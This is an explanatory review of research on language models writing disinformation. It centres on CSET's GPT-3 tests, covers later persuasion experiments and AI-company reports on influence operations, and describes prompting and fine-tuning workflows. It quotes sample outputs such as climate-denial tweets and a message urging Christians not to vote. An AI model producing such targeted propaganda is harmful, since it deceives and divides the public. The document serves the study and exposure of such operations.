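# CSET's "Truth, Lies, and Automation": can language models scale up disinformation?

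## What did the report test, and what did it find?

### Background

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to sway a target audience's opinions. Many spread disinformation, which is false or misleading material meant to deceive, but carefully chosen and framed true stories can work just as well. The most famous influence operation this century is Russia's effort to interfere in the 2016 US presidential election. Much of its online writing came from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans.

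Hundreds of people worked together at the Internet Research Agency (IRA) to widen existing divisions in American society, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The IRA wanted to deepen and entrench attitudes that people already held rather than win converts, according to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*. Anyone who runs such an operation must also decide where to find writers, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of language models, describes the usual choice. In-house staff can keep a secret but may not know their audience's language and culture, while freelancers in the target country know both but can more easily expose the operation.

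A machine that wrote convincing posts would ease both problems, and one seemed to arrive in May 2020, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes a piece of text, called a prompt, and continues it with words that are likely to follow. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, according to the security news site Threatpost. OpenAI had at first held back the full GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, and it let only approved users work with GPT-3.

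Researchers had begun to test that fear before CSET did. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes three experiments on whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible and whether the stories could influence opinions on foreign policy. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), researchers at CTEC, a centre that studies terrorism and extremism, described their earlier attempt to make GPT-2 imitate the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters. Training took 10 to 12 hours, and the results consistently kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto. The researchers found GPT-3 much more flexible and much easier to start using.

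Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) widened the question to the range of writing that a modern campaign needs. CSET published their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, on 19 May 2021. Ben Buchanan directed CSET's CyberAI Project, which studies cybersecurity and AI together. According to CSET's *Can AI write disinformation*, his co-authors were Andrew Lohn, who had a doctorate in electrical engineering and had worked at the RAND Corporation; Katerina Sedova, who had led engineering teams at Microsoft before she turned to disinformation research; and Micah Musser, a research analyst with a degree in government. OpenAI gave the team free access to GPT-3, and they worked with it for about six months. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, wrongly called the model "freely-available".

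### The human-machine team

"Truth, Lies, and Automation" studied what it called a human-machine team, in which a person and GPT-3 take turns. It did not examine whether GPT-3 could run a disinformation campaign by itself.

The person using the model, or operator, first writes a prompt, which may contain an instruction, a few examples of the text they want, or both. A short prompt is enough. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* describes a harmless demonstration in which the team built a mock social media feed, entered five recent tweets from CSET's own account, and got a stream of new tweets in the same style.

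Next, the model generates continuations by picking words by probability, so one prompt can lead to many different results, some of them useless. The operator reads through these, keeps the best and corrects the mistakes. For instance, when the team had GPT-3 write a news article about a June 2020 protest at Lafayette Park in Washington, the draft referred to "Mayor Trump", and a person had to catch the error. The operator can then use the text as it stands, or learn from what went wrong, write a better prompt and repeat the process. Musser told Breaking Defense that the best results came from "rapidly iterating feedback loops between a human and a model".

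In September 2020 the *Guardian* ran an op-ed under a headline that credited a robot with the entire article. In a note at the bottom of the page, quoted by Mind Matters (2020), the editors explained that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and that they had taken the best parts, cutting lines and rearranging paragraphs. They added that this took less time than editing many human op-eds. This matters for disinformation because a person still selected the text, but did so quickly.

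An operator with some technical skill can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small, specific set of texts. Unlike a prompt, this changes the model itself. The team tried fine-tuning in one of the tasks below.

### The five writing tasks

"Truth, Lies, and Automation" covers six tasks common in modern disinformation campaigns. Five test writing, and the sixth, persuasion, required an opinion survey. For ethical reasons, the team never released its material in a live campaign, so the results describe the texts but not their effects in the real world.

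**Narrative reiteration** means writing many short, varied messages that push one theme, which was much of the IRA's daily work. The researchers gave GPT-3 a set of climate change denial tweets and had it write more. One of the new tweets, which Dunhill reproduces, attacked the campaigner Greta Thunberg for not being a scientist and complained about people with hidden agendas who politicise science. Another described climate change as a new form of communism. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 "excels with little human involvement" at this task, the highest rating they gave any of the six tasks.

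Short messages suit the model because a tweet ends before the text can go wrong. Musser told SC Media's *GPT-3 disinformation campaigns increasingly realistic* that when people could still spot GPT-3's writing, it was usually because a long passage had drifted off topic. The evidence for the top rating is thin. Threatpost reported that the team showed tweets to Georgetown students and asked whether they were believable, but CSET's summary gives no score for the task. The researchers also used only one prompt, which was too narrow for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which borrowed the task a year later and replaced the prompt with 87 claims about COVID-19 and climate change. One good result on climate denial, which has many examples online to learn from, does not show that GPT-3 would have done equally well with a newer or more obscure theme. Its training data predated the pandemic,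 and Lohn found that it did not have a firm understanding of COVID.

**Narrative elaboration** is a more demanding task, in which GPT-3 writes a medium-length story that fits a chosen worldview, given only a headline. The team took headlines from three outlets with very different outlooks, the *New York Times*, the *Epoch Times* and the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times*. To check whether GPT-3's articles matched the style of the outlet each headline came from, the researchers used a classifier, a program they built to sort articles by outlet, instead of human readers. According to an interview with Lohn on CSET's site, the match rate for the *New York Times* was only 52%. Blind guessing among three outlets would be right about a third of the time, so the headline did influence GPT-3's style, but not consistently enough for an operator to rely on.

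"Truth, Lies, and Automation" found that extreme headlines controlled the model's output more effectively than neutral ones. A neutral headline left the model many plausible ways to continue, so its articles varied, while a strongly slanted headline narrowed the options. This makes the technique more useful to a propagandist than to someone trying to imitate a sober newspaper.

Fine-tuning largely fixed the problem of style. The researchers trained the older and much smaller GPT-2 further on news text, and its writing matched each outlet significantly better. Lohn said that this took a small dataset and half an hour of training. It may be the most practical finding of the tests, since anyone could download GPT-2 for free and use it without permission. But the classifier measured only how closely an article resembled an outlet's style, not whether it was coherent, and GPT-3's writing tended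 to lose its logical thread after a few paragraphs.

Accounts from the time differ on whether anyone outside the team read the longer pieces. According to some early coverage, the researchers showed no articles to volunteers. Breaking Defense reported that they removed the worst errors from a single article, the Lafayette Park story, and then passed it around among colleagues at CSET, most of whom had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written it. The two accounts are compatible if colleagues do not count as volunteers.

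Outside readers did take part in the test of **narrative manipulation**, which means rewriting a real news story so that its tone and conclusion serve a chosen side. GPT-3 had to rewrite five Associated Press (AP) stories, each on a different event, to take a strong position for or against (Infosecurity Magazine, 2021). The model summarised a story and then wrote a new version with the required slant. Lohn and Musser (2021) showed one result in *Disinformation at Scale*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference that August. The AP had reported on 6 January 2021 that Donald Trump did not ask supporters to disperse after they stormed the US Capitol. In GPT-3's version, Trump was saddened by the chaos and wanted supporters to be peaceful, but understood that passions run deep.

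Georgetown students judged the results. Threatpost reports that for 11 of 20 rewrites, at least one student believed the piece was authentic. That is a low bar, and the other nine rewrites convinced nobody. The genuine articles scored higher for authenticity. (Threatpost describes the 20 as versions of one AP article, but Infosecurity Magazine reports five stories, which would mean four versions of each.) The authors said that GPT-3 did "reasonably well" with little supervision and that their study was small.

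The journalist who interviewed Lohn thought GPT-3 was not so much rewriting the AP's information as writing a new and often vague story on a similar theme. The Capitol example supports this, because GPT-3 gave Trump feelings and wishes that the quoted AP passage does not contain. A skilled propagandist would keep the facts and shift the emphasis. The difference may not matter much for disinformation, but it does make the text easier to check against the original.

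**Narrative seeding** means inventing new stories from which a conspiracy theory might grow. The team used QAnon as its example. QAnon's followers believe that Trump was fighting a secret war against a global child-trafficking ring, and they took their cues from cryptic posts by an anonymous figure called Q. The researchers gave GPT-3 a one-sentence instruction and six of Q's messages, and it produced similar short questions and ominous hints about QAnon's usual villains. The output named Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton, because of an association in the training data; Musser pointed out at Black Hat that nothing in the input mentioned her.

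QAnon was easy to imitate, as the authors more or less admitted. Q's posts are vague and sometimes make no sense, so GPT-3's tendency to become incoherent and state falsehoods was not a drawback. The authors also argued that volume could make up for a low success rate. In a Vice article that CSET reposted as *The next QAnon conspiracy could be created by robots*, they suggest that an operator who spreads many narratives has a better chance of one going viral. They couldn't test this because showing new conspiracy material to believers would have been unethical, and they called this "a significant limitation" of that part of the research. They showed that GPT-3 could copy Q's style, which is far from showing that it could start a movement.

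**Narrative wedging**, the last of the five, means writing to members of a particular group to set them against others or prompt them to act. The researchers wrote 11 prompts. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which reused all of them, some were meant to get Christians, Jews or Muslims to vote Democratic, vote Republican or stay home, and others were meant to stir up division, such as through anti-Black racism. One of the resulting messages told Christians that only the blood of Christ, not voting, saves souls. This message is useful to someone who wants believers not to vote because it sounds like something a believer might write.

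The authors reported that a human-machine team could produce credible targeted messages "in just minutes". As with the climate tweets, CSET's summary gives no reader scores to support "credible". The person mattered more here than in the climate task, both in working out the prompts and in choosing among the results. GPT-3 also fell back on stereotypes and racist language, which the authors singled out as a particular concern. Such language would be a fault in almost any other product, but it helps someone producing disinformation. The Vice article claimed that GPT-3, paired with a human, could help turn online activity into real-world action. The tests could not have shown this, because the team posted nothing.

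### From small samples to large claims

Buchanan and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation operation, but could help them create moderate- to high-quality messages at a much greater scale than before. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes them as saying that no existing autonomous system "could replace the entirety of the IRA", Russia's Internet Research Agency. They imagined a campaign in which senior managers give instructions to a machine instead of overseeing teams of writers, then pick the most promising results.

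The tests support the claim about quality, most firmly for short messages, though the samples were small and the judges few. None of the five tasks measured scale, which "Truth, Lies, and Automation" inferred from the model's speed and low price. Lohn and Musser later estimated the cost. They assumed that the processors needed to run GPT-3 cost about $50 an hour and that the model takes 50 milliseconds to write a token, which is a word or piece of a word. A tweet of 30 tokens then takes 1.5 seconds and costs about two cents. By their figures, Twitter carried about 850 million tweets a day. To write 1% of them, an operator would need about 150 copies of GPT-3 running around the clock, at $65 million a year, and about 350,000 accounts if each posted once an hour. Lohn thought that most groups could not afford this but a nation-state could.

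That calculation leaves out the people who select the tweets. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator can read ten candidate tweets and choose one every minute. In an eight-hour day that makes 480 tweets, far more than most people could write. But 1% of Twitter was 8.5 million tweets a day, and choosing those by hand would take more than 17,000 operators. A campaign using GPT-3 could hardly reach that volume with the careful selection that produced the best results from humans and GPT-3 working together. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* treats reliability as the real bottleneck because, if the output needs extensive editing, the cost and risk may be no lower than those of hiring writers.

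The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but argued that GPT-3's output was hit-or-miss, needed heavy curation even at tweet length, and would be no use to a troll farm that already knew its talking points. The article offers no test of its own. Its claim that the model was as likely to produce gibberish as an answer fits poorly with what the CSET team saw in the climate task, though it was more accurate about the longer articles.

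The authors also had to infer whether states could use such a model. They judged that deploying an algorithm like GPT-3's was well within the capacity of foreign governments, especially China and Russia, and that finding the computing power to train and run one would be harder but "almost certainly possible". This judgment had some support, because researchers at the Chinese company Huawei had already built a Chinese-language model of similar size. But the authors had no evidence that any government was using one. When Breaking Defense asked about that, Musser said "the best we can do at this point is guess".

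"Truth, Lies, and Automation" calls its results a low-end estimate of what systems like GPT-3 could offer, because adversaries would have more money and technical skill than a think tank team, and fewer scruples. That is reasonable as a claim about capability, and better models were bound to come. It is less clearly right about the tests themselves, because patient researchers chose the themes and often the outputs too, and QAnon in particular suited the model's strengths.

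The CSET researchers wrote that their study showed the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of a future in which automated messages of division and deception spread across the internet, and that it was hard to know whether adversaries would choose to pursue it. However, a blurb on CSET's own news pages said the report had used GPT-3 to reveal "an inevitable future".

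## Can text written by a language model change people's minds?

"Truth, Lies, and Automation" tested persuasion, its sixth task, by surveying about 1,700 people on whether the United States should withdraw its remaining troops from Afghanistan and whether it should impose sanctions on China.

### The survey on Afghanistan and China

GPT-3 wrote short statements for and against each policy, and people chose which ones to use. Participants read the chosen messages (five in the China example CSET reported) and then gave their own view on the policy. The researchers compared these views with those of a control group.

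Lohn and Musser showed some of the messages at Black Hat. One argued for leaving Afghanistan because the war was fruitless and had put the US in debt. Another argued for staying because the US still had an interest in Afghan stability. Each is a few sentences of assertions, similar to what a person might type in a comment section.

The team also tailored some messages to the reader's ideology or party. One message for sanctions said that President Obama had failed to stand up to China and that President Trump must not repeat the mistake, which sounds like an appeal to Republicans. One message against sanctions called them "senseless self-harm" that would make it harder for China to cooperate on climate change, an argument more likely to work on Democrats.

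CSET reported that messages on both issues led respondents to change their positions, and that the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. Breaking Defense, which covered an event where the researchers discussed their findings, reported that people who read arguments against sanctions were 50% more likely than the control group to oppose them. The two figures cannot describe the same comparison, because doubling is a 100% increase. If 20% of the control group opposed sanctions, for example, doubling would bring the share to 40%, while a 50% increase would bring it to only 30%. CSET's figure deserves more weight because the researchers published it themselves, while the other is a reporter's paraphrase of a talk. But neither account gives the starting share, so the size of the effect is unclear. Doubling a 4% share would add only 4 percentage points, compared with 20 in the example above.

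The design has other limits. Participants saw the messages because they were taking a survey, whereas someone scrolling through a social media feed can ignore them. The researchers polled people soon after they had read the messages, and Musser told Breaking Defense that nobody knew how long the effects would last. Lohn and Musser told SC Media that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a person, or whether any tweet that made an argument would have moved people just as far. The second doubt is serious because many people have no firm opinion about sanctions on China, and five messages that all point one way might shift their answers no matter who wrote them.

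Musser thought this was worrying in itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Musser said at Black Hat that if a mass of mediocre arguments can change opinions, then GPT-3 "might not need to be particularly good". That is plausible, but five messages in one sitting are weak evidence about the effect of a much larger number.

In earlier experiments, reported in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Sarah Kreps, Miles McCain and Miles Brundage found that reading GPT-2's news stories barely changed people's views on foreign policy. Yet the same readers rated machine-written news as at least as credible as human-written news, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. People can therefore believe a story is genuine without changing their opinions. Besides coming from a newer model, the CSET messages had the advantage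 of arguing openly for a policy instead of reporting the news.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) ran a stronger test, comparing GPT-3 with people who write propaganda for a living. Josh Goldstein worked at CSET and the other researchers were at Stanford University. They started with six short articles, of 151 to 308 words, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences that made the original article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded only drafts that were much too long or too short. They chose articles over tweets to make the test harder.

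The team then reduced each original article to a single claim. One was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person rated four of the six claims without reading anything about them, then read an article about each of the other two before rating it.

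| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, after removing two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Real propaganda nearly doubled agreement, raising it by 23 percentage points. GPT-3's articles raised it by 19.1 points, about five-sixths as much, though nobody had screened them for quality.

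The remaining rows of the table show results for the human-machine team. A person read all 18 articles and found two that never made the intended claim. Without those two, the gap between GPT-3 and the real propaganda was no longer statistically significant. Improving the prompt worked about as well. The researchers corrected typos and grammatical errors in the example articles, which came from the original propaganda, and gave GPT-3 a clear statement of the claim, as a fluent English speaker might. Both tasks are quick, which weakens the objection about heavy editing, at least for short articles on a fixed theme.

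The figure of 52.7%, which puts GPT-3 ahead of the real propaganda, needs more caution. The researchers identified the best of the three articles on each topic by looking at which one respondents agreed with most, and then reported that agreement as the result. Some of those winners will have been lucky, and the real propaganda had only one article per topic, so it had no such chance. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay a test audience to find out. (Goldstein and colleagues suggest that operators could crowdsource the choice.)

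Few Americans are likely to have had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia was paying for the border wall, so readers who agreed with the claim in the survey may have done so because the article was all they had ever heard on the subject. That is still a success for a propagandist, but it is easier than changing a firmly held belief. The effects were fairly consistent across parties, demographic groups and levels of news consumption.

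The researchers worried that their method might favour GPT-3, because they had given it the point they later asked people about. So they also asked whether each article was trustworthy and well written. GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists, though the standard was low, since only 38.7% of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy. *Generative propaganda*, a later survey experiment, used articles that a Russian-linked site published before and after it adopted AI.

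### Telling true from false, and human from machine

Disinformation can also work by fooling readers who are trying to judge whether a statement is true. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested this with 697 people. They collected true and false tweets by Twitter users on 11 subjects, including vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth, and had GPT-3 write its own. Participants judged whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

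Participants recognised false tweets as false 92% of the time when people wrote them and 89% of the time when GPT-3 did. GPT-3 was therefore better at deceiving them, but the authors call the effect small. The difference was four times as large for accurate tweets, with participants recognising 84% of GPT-3's as accurate and 72% of those by people. On these numbers, GPT-3 would be more useful to a health agency than to someone spreading disinformation.

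Participants could not tell human tweets from GPT-3's. They labelled 63% of each as human. Their confidence that they could spot AI writing fell from 2.69 to 1.70 on a five-point scale during the survey, before anyone had told them their scores. These results support Lohn and Musser's view that readers have little hope of detecting such posts from the text alone.

The participants knew that some tweets were false and most held a university degree, so they were probably harder to fool than ordinary Twitter users. But the test also favored GPT-3, because the researchers used only the tweets in which it had done what they asked. It produced disinformation in 80 of 102 attempts, so roughly one request in five failed, and a person had to sort the failures from the rest.

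### Opinions that people already hold

People are harder to persuade on subjects they have already thought about. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 4,829 people. The policies ranged from a public smoking ban, which divides Americans less, to an assault weapons ban, on which they are highly polarised. The others were a carbon tax, a child tax credit, paid parental leave and automatic voter registration. Control groups read neutral text on unrelated topics.

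The messages typically moved support by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This isn't directly comparable to the 19-point gain from GPT-3's propaganda, because Goldstein and colleagues counted how many people agreed with a claim, while Bai and colleagues averaged how strongly people supported a policy. An average can rise by 3 points if everyone moves slightly, or if about one person in eight moves by 25 points, the distance from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" on a five-point scale. Even so, the shifts are small, and the subject matter probably explains much of the difference, since a stranger's paragraph has less effect on someone's view of gun control than on their view of who is paying for a wall.

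Messages by ordinary people were about as persuasive as the models' messages. This fills a gap left by Lohn and Musser, though the comparison was with lay people, not professional campaigners. The effects appeared larger among Democrats and people who already leaned towards the policy. That pattern would suit an operation like the Internet Research Agency's, which aimed to harden existing attitudes.

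### Does tailoring help?

One fear about language models is that they could write a different message for every reader. Software could already predict people's psychological traits from their data, but a person still had to write the message for each type of reader, which took time and money. A language model eliminates that work and expense. Whether this matters depends on how much more persuasive tailored messages are, and CSET's summary of its survey doesn't give separate results for tailored and untailored messages.

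To answer this question, Argyle and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with nearly 3,700 US adults, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, according to PsyPost (2026). Preregistered means that they committed to their plan before collecting the data. A language model wrote all the messages in a consistent style, so the researchers could change how closely a message fitted its reader without changing much else. They compared highly tailored messages and interactive chats with a single, well-written generic argument, starting with immigration.

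According to a PsyPost headline, AI revealed flaws in major theories of political persuasion, which suggests that tailoring messages and holding conversations added less than those theories predict. If so, cheap personalisation is less valuable to an influence operation than it sounds. An operator might still tailor posts to make a fake account sound like a member of the group it is addressing.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

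More recent experiments have mostly replaced the single message with a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had people talk to one of 19 models across three experiments. Of the eight persuasion strategies they told models to use, the most effective was relying on information, which added 2.26 percentage points to the effect of simply asking the model to persuade. They did not compare the models with human campaigning.

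Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, using two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, which is cheaper than the rate for students from other states. Others discussed the same policy with a chatbot that argued for it. A placebo group watched a video unrelated to politics.

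The human advocate's video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points over the placebo group, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The chatbots' results ranged from 18.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In similar earlier work with an older model, Claude 3.5, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

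There is less evidence for the headline claim that these models outperform campaign advertisements than the total of 19,145 participants suggests. The first experiment tested only four of the seven models, and the second had no human comparison. The first was also meant to include a human video against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left viewers with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, in which such a video had moved opinion by 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants lowered this to 5.9 points, against 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots were more persuasive with or without the adjustment, but it accounts for about half of their lead on this issue.

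The chatbots also had far more words to work with. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant 68, while a video of under a minute has time for perhaps 150 words and isn't interactive. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation with a chatbot is more persuasive than a short advertisement, but not that the chatbot argued better than a person would have in the same conversation.

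Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made language models substantially more persuasive, but their own results suggest this is too simple. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, even though it had scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The effect of instructions was also unpredictable. The information-based prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues slightly helped three of the models in the first experiment but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

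The evidence is weak on how long these changes last. Chen and colleagues asked for opinions immediately after the conversation, and Goldstein and colleagues asked in the same survey that presented the articles. Goldstein's team then told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. This was ethical, but it meant that a later survey could not have measured how the propaganda's effect would have worn off by itself.

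People in the chatbot experiments also chose to take part and gave the chatbot their attention, which an anonymous account on social media cannot count on. People's beliefs about the source can also matter. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, on topics where they disagreed with most academic economists. ChatGPT persuaded people in both parties, but it was less persuasive when participants had first read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. Readers of a covert campaign get no such warning, because its operators hide who is behind the messages.

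## Have influence operations used language models, and what for?

In 2021 Musser could only guess whether any government was using a language model to write disinformation. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed one of the earliest documented cases, a fake American news site called DC Weekly that was part of a Russian influence operation. OpenAI began publishing cases involving its own products in 2024. Ben Nimmo, its principal investigator, told reporters that May that the operators used both human writers and AI, "mixing the two" (Michigan Public, 2024). AI helped them produce more content and better translations.

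### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly had fake journalists, a professional template and a constant supply of news. Its purpose was to plant made-up stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, among ordinary-looking articles. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

The best before-and-after evidence on AI in propaganda comes from DC Weekly. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and three colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied every story word for word from a small group of other websites, mainly the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They changed little beyond the name of the outlet. From 20 September the wording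 was new, and searches for snippets of it found nothing, but the facts, quotations and images still matched a story that another outlet had published the same day.

The operators also forgot to delete some of the model's notes. One article from the first day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News. Other notes revealed the instructions, such as to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. A real operation was therefore using GPT-3 for narrative manipulation, one of the tasks CSET had tested it on.

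After DC Weekly adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time. The operators also used AI to help choose what to publish. Leaked notes show that it scored source articles for importance and gave a 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency.

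The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. Their main measure was entropy, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as its text spreads over more of them. Across 28 topics, average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because entropy measures how mixed each article was, not how varied the site was. A site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. DC Weekly began to take stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The model translated the Russian stories and could add slant to any story that lacked it. Guns and crime also became more prominent, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though they could not tell whether the operators had intended this.

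To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website about equally credible in both periods, with a gap of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

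The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the survey compared AI rewrites with published partisan journalism, a higher standard than most propagandists' own writing. But the researchers think the rewritten news served mainly as a backdrop for the invented stories. Their study shows that AI made the backdrop cheaper to produce without making it noticeably worse, but not that AI helped the yacht story reach Congress.

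### Two Chinese campaigns and a fake institute

Investigators often grade an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, a six-category rating from the Brookings Institution. A Category One operation stays on one platform, and nobody outside the operation picks up its material. A Category Two operation usually uses several platforms but still has no outside audience, while a Category Three operation shows some sign of having a real outside audience. Operations in the higher categories have reached established media or a broad public. A high rating means that material spread widely, but it is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

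Most operations that AI companies report are near the bottom. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who produced short comments and cartoons for social media. The first, called "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", requested bulk comments with character limits and a colloquial tone, and cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

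Few people reacted to the posts. OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One, and CyberScoop reports ratings of one and two for the two campaigns.

Both groups also used ChatGPT to edit work reports. The data centre group asked it to write code to automate logins across several platforms, extract usernames, and format data for worksheets. In one report, the group analysed Facebook's groups, advertising and recommendation systems, and advised using believable everyday personas and backup accounts.

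A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August was more elaborate, but AI had a smaller part in it. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with its own index of national sovereignty. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts that linked to the institute's website, but not to write the articles on the site. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere online, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The institute also listed eminent people as its experts, including at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never heard of it, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category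 Three, partly because its Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two operations that had reached much further. It rated the Russian one, "Dark Clark", Category Five, its first at that level. It rated the Iranian one Category Four, the same rating it had given earlier to a Chinese operation that placed long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them.

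Dark Clark tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. It is named after Mia Clark, the fictitious head of a think tank called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre publicly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people, who wrote most of its material themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

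The operators of Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. The reports covered pay scales, hiring and firing, and these details convinced OpenAI that the operators controlled the centre. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). One exception was a set of fake leaked documents. CSET had imagined language models replacing writers, but in Dark Clark people still did most of the writing.

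The evidence that the operations reached an audience comes from the responses of journalists and governments. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake audio clip that the operators released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, which suggests the rumour had spread, though officials may also deny a dangerous rumour before many people have heard it.

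The Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines", used AI more directly for writing. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026), it invented at least seven journalists and used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles. The operators also produced social media comments in bulk. Johnson reports that many of the articles drew few comments or reactions, so the Category Four rating reflects where they appeared more than how readers responded.

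Some claims of success come from operators' reports to their superiors, who presumably wanted good news. OpenAI looked into the campaigns in these reports. It found that the ones that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than the ones that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

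### Nine cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence cases that involved its model Claude. The users ranged from state institutions to a lone marketer.

| Case | What Claude did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and staff assessments | Four |
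| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and multilingual content | Three |
| Fake news supporting the Awami League, Bangladesh | Batches of invented stories for videos | Three |
| Campaign linked to UAE officials, against the Muslim Brotherhood | UN testimony, dossiers and intelligence briefs | Three |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
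| Turkish company's election platform, Malaysia | Voter targeting and management of fake accounts | Two |
| Network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonation of an activist, profiles of people in Iran | Two |
| Political posts, Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Writers for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |

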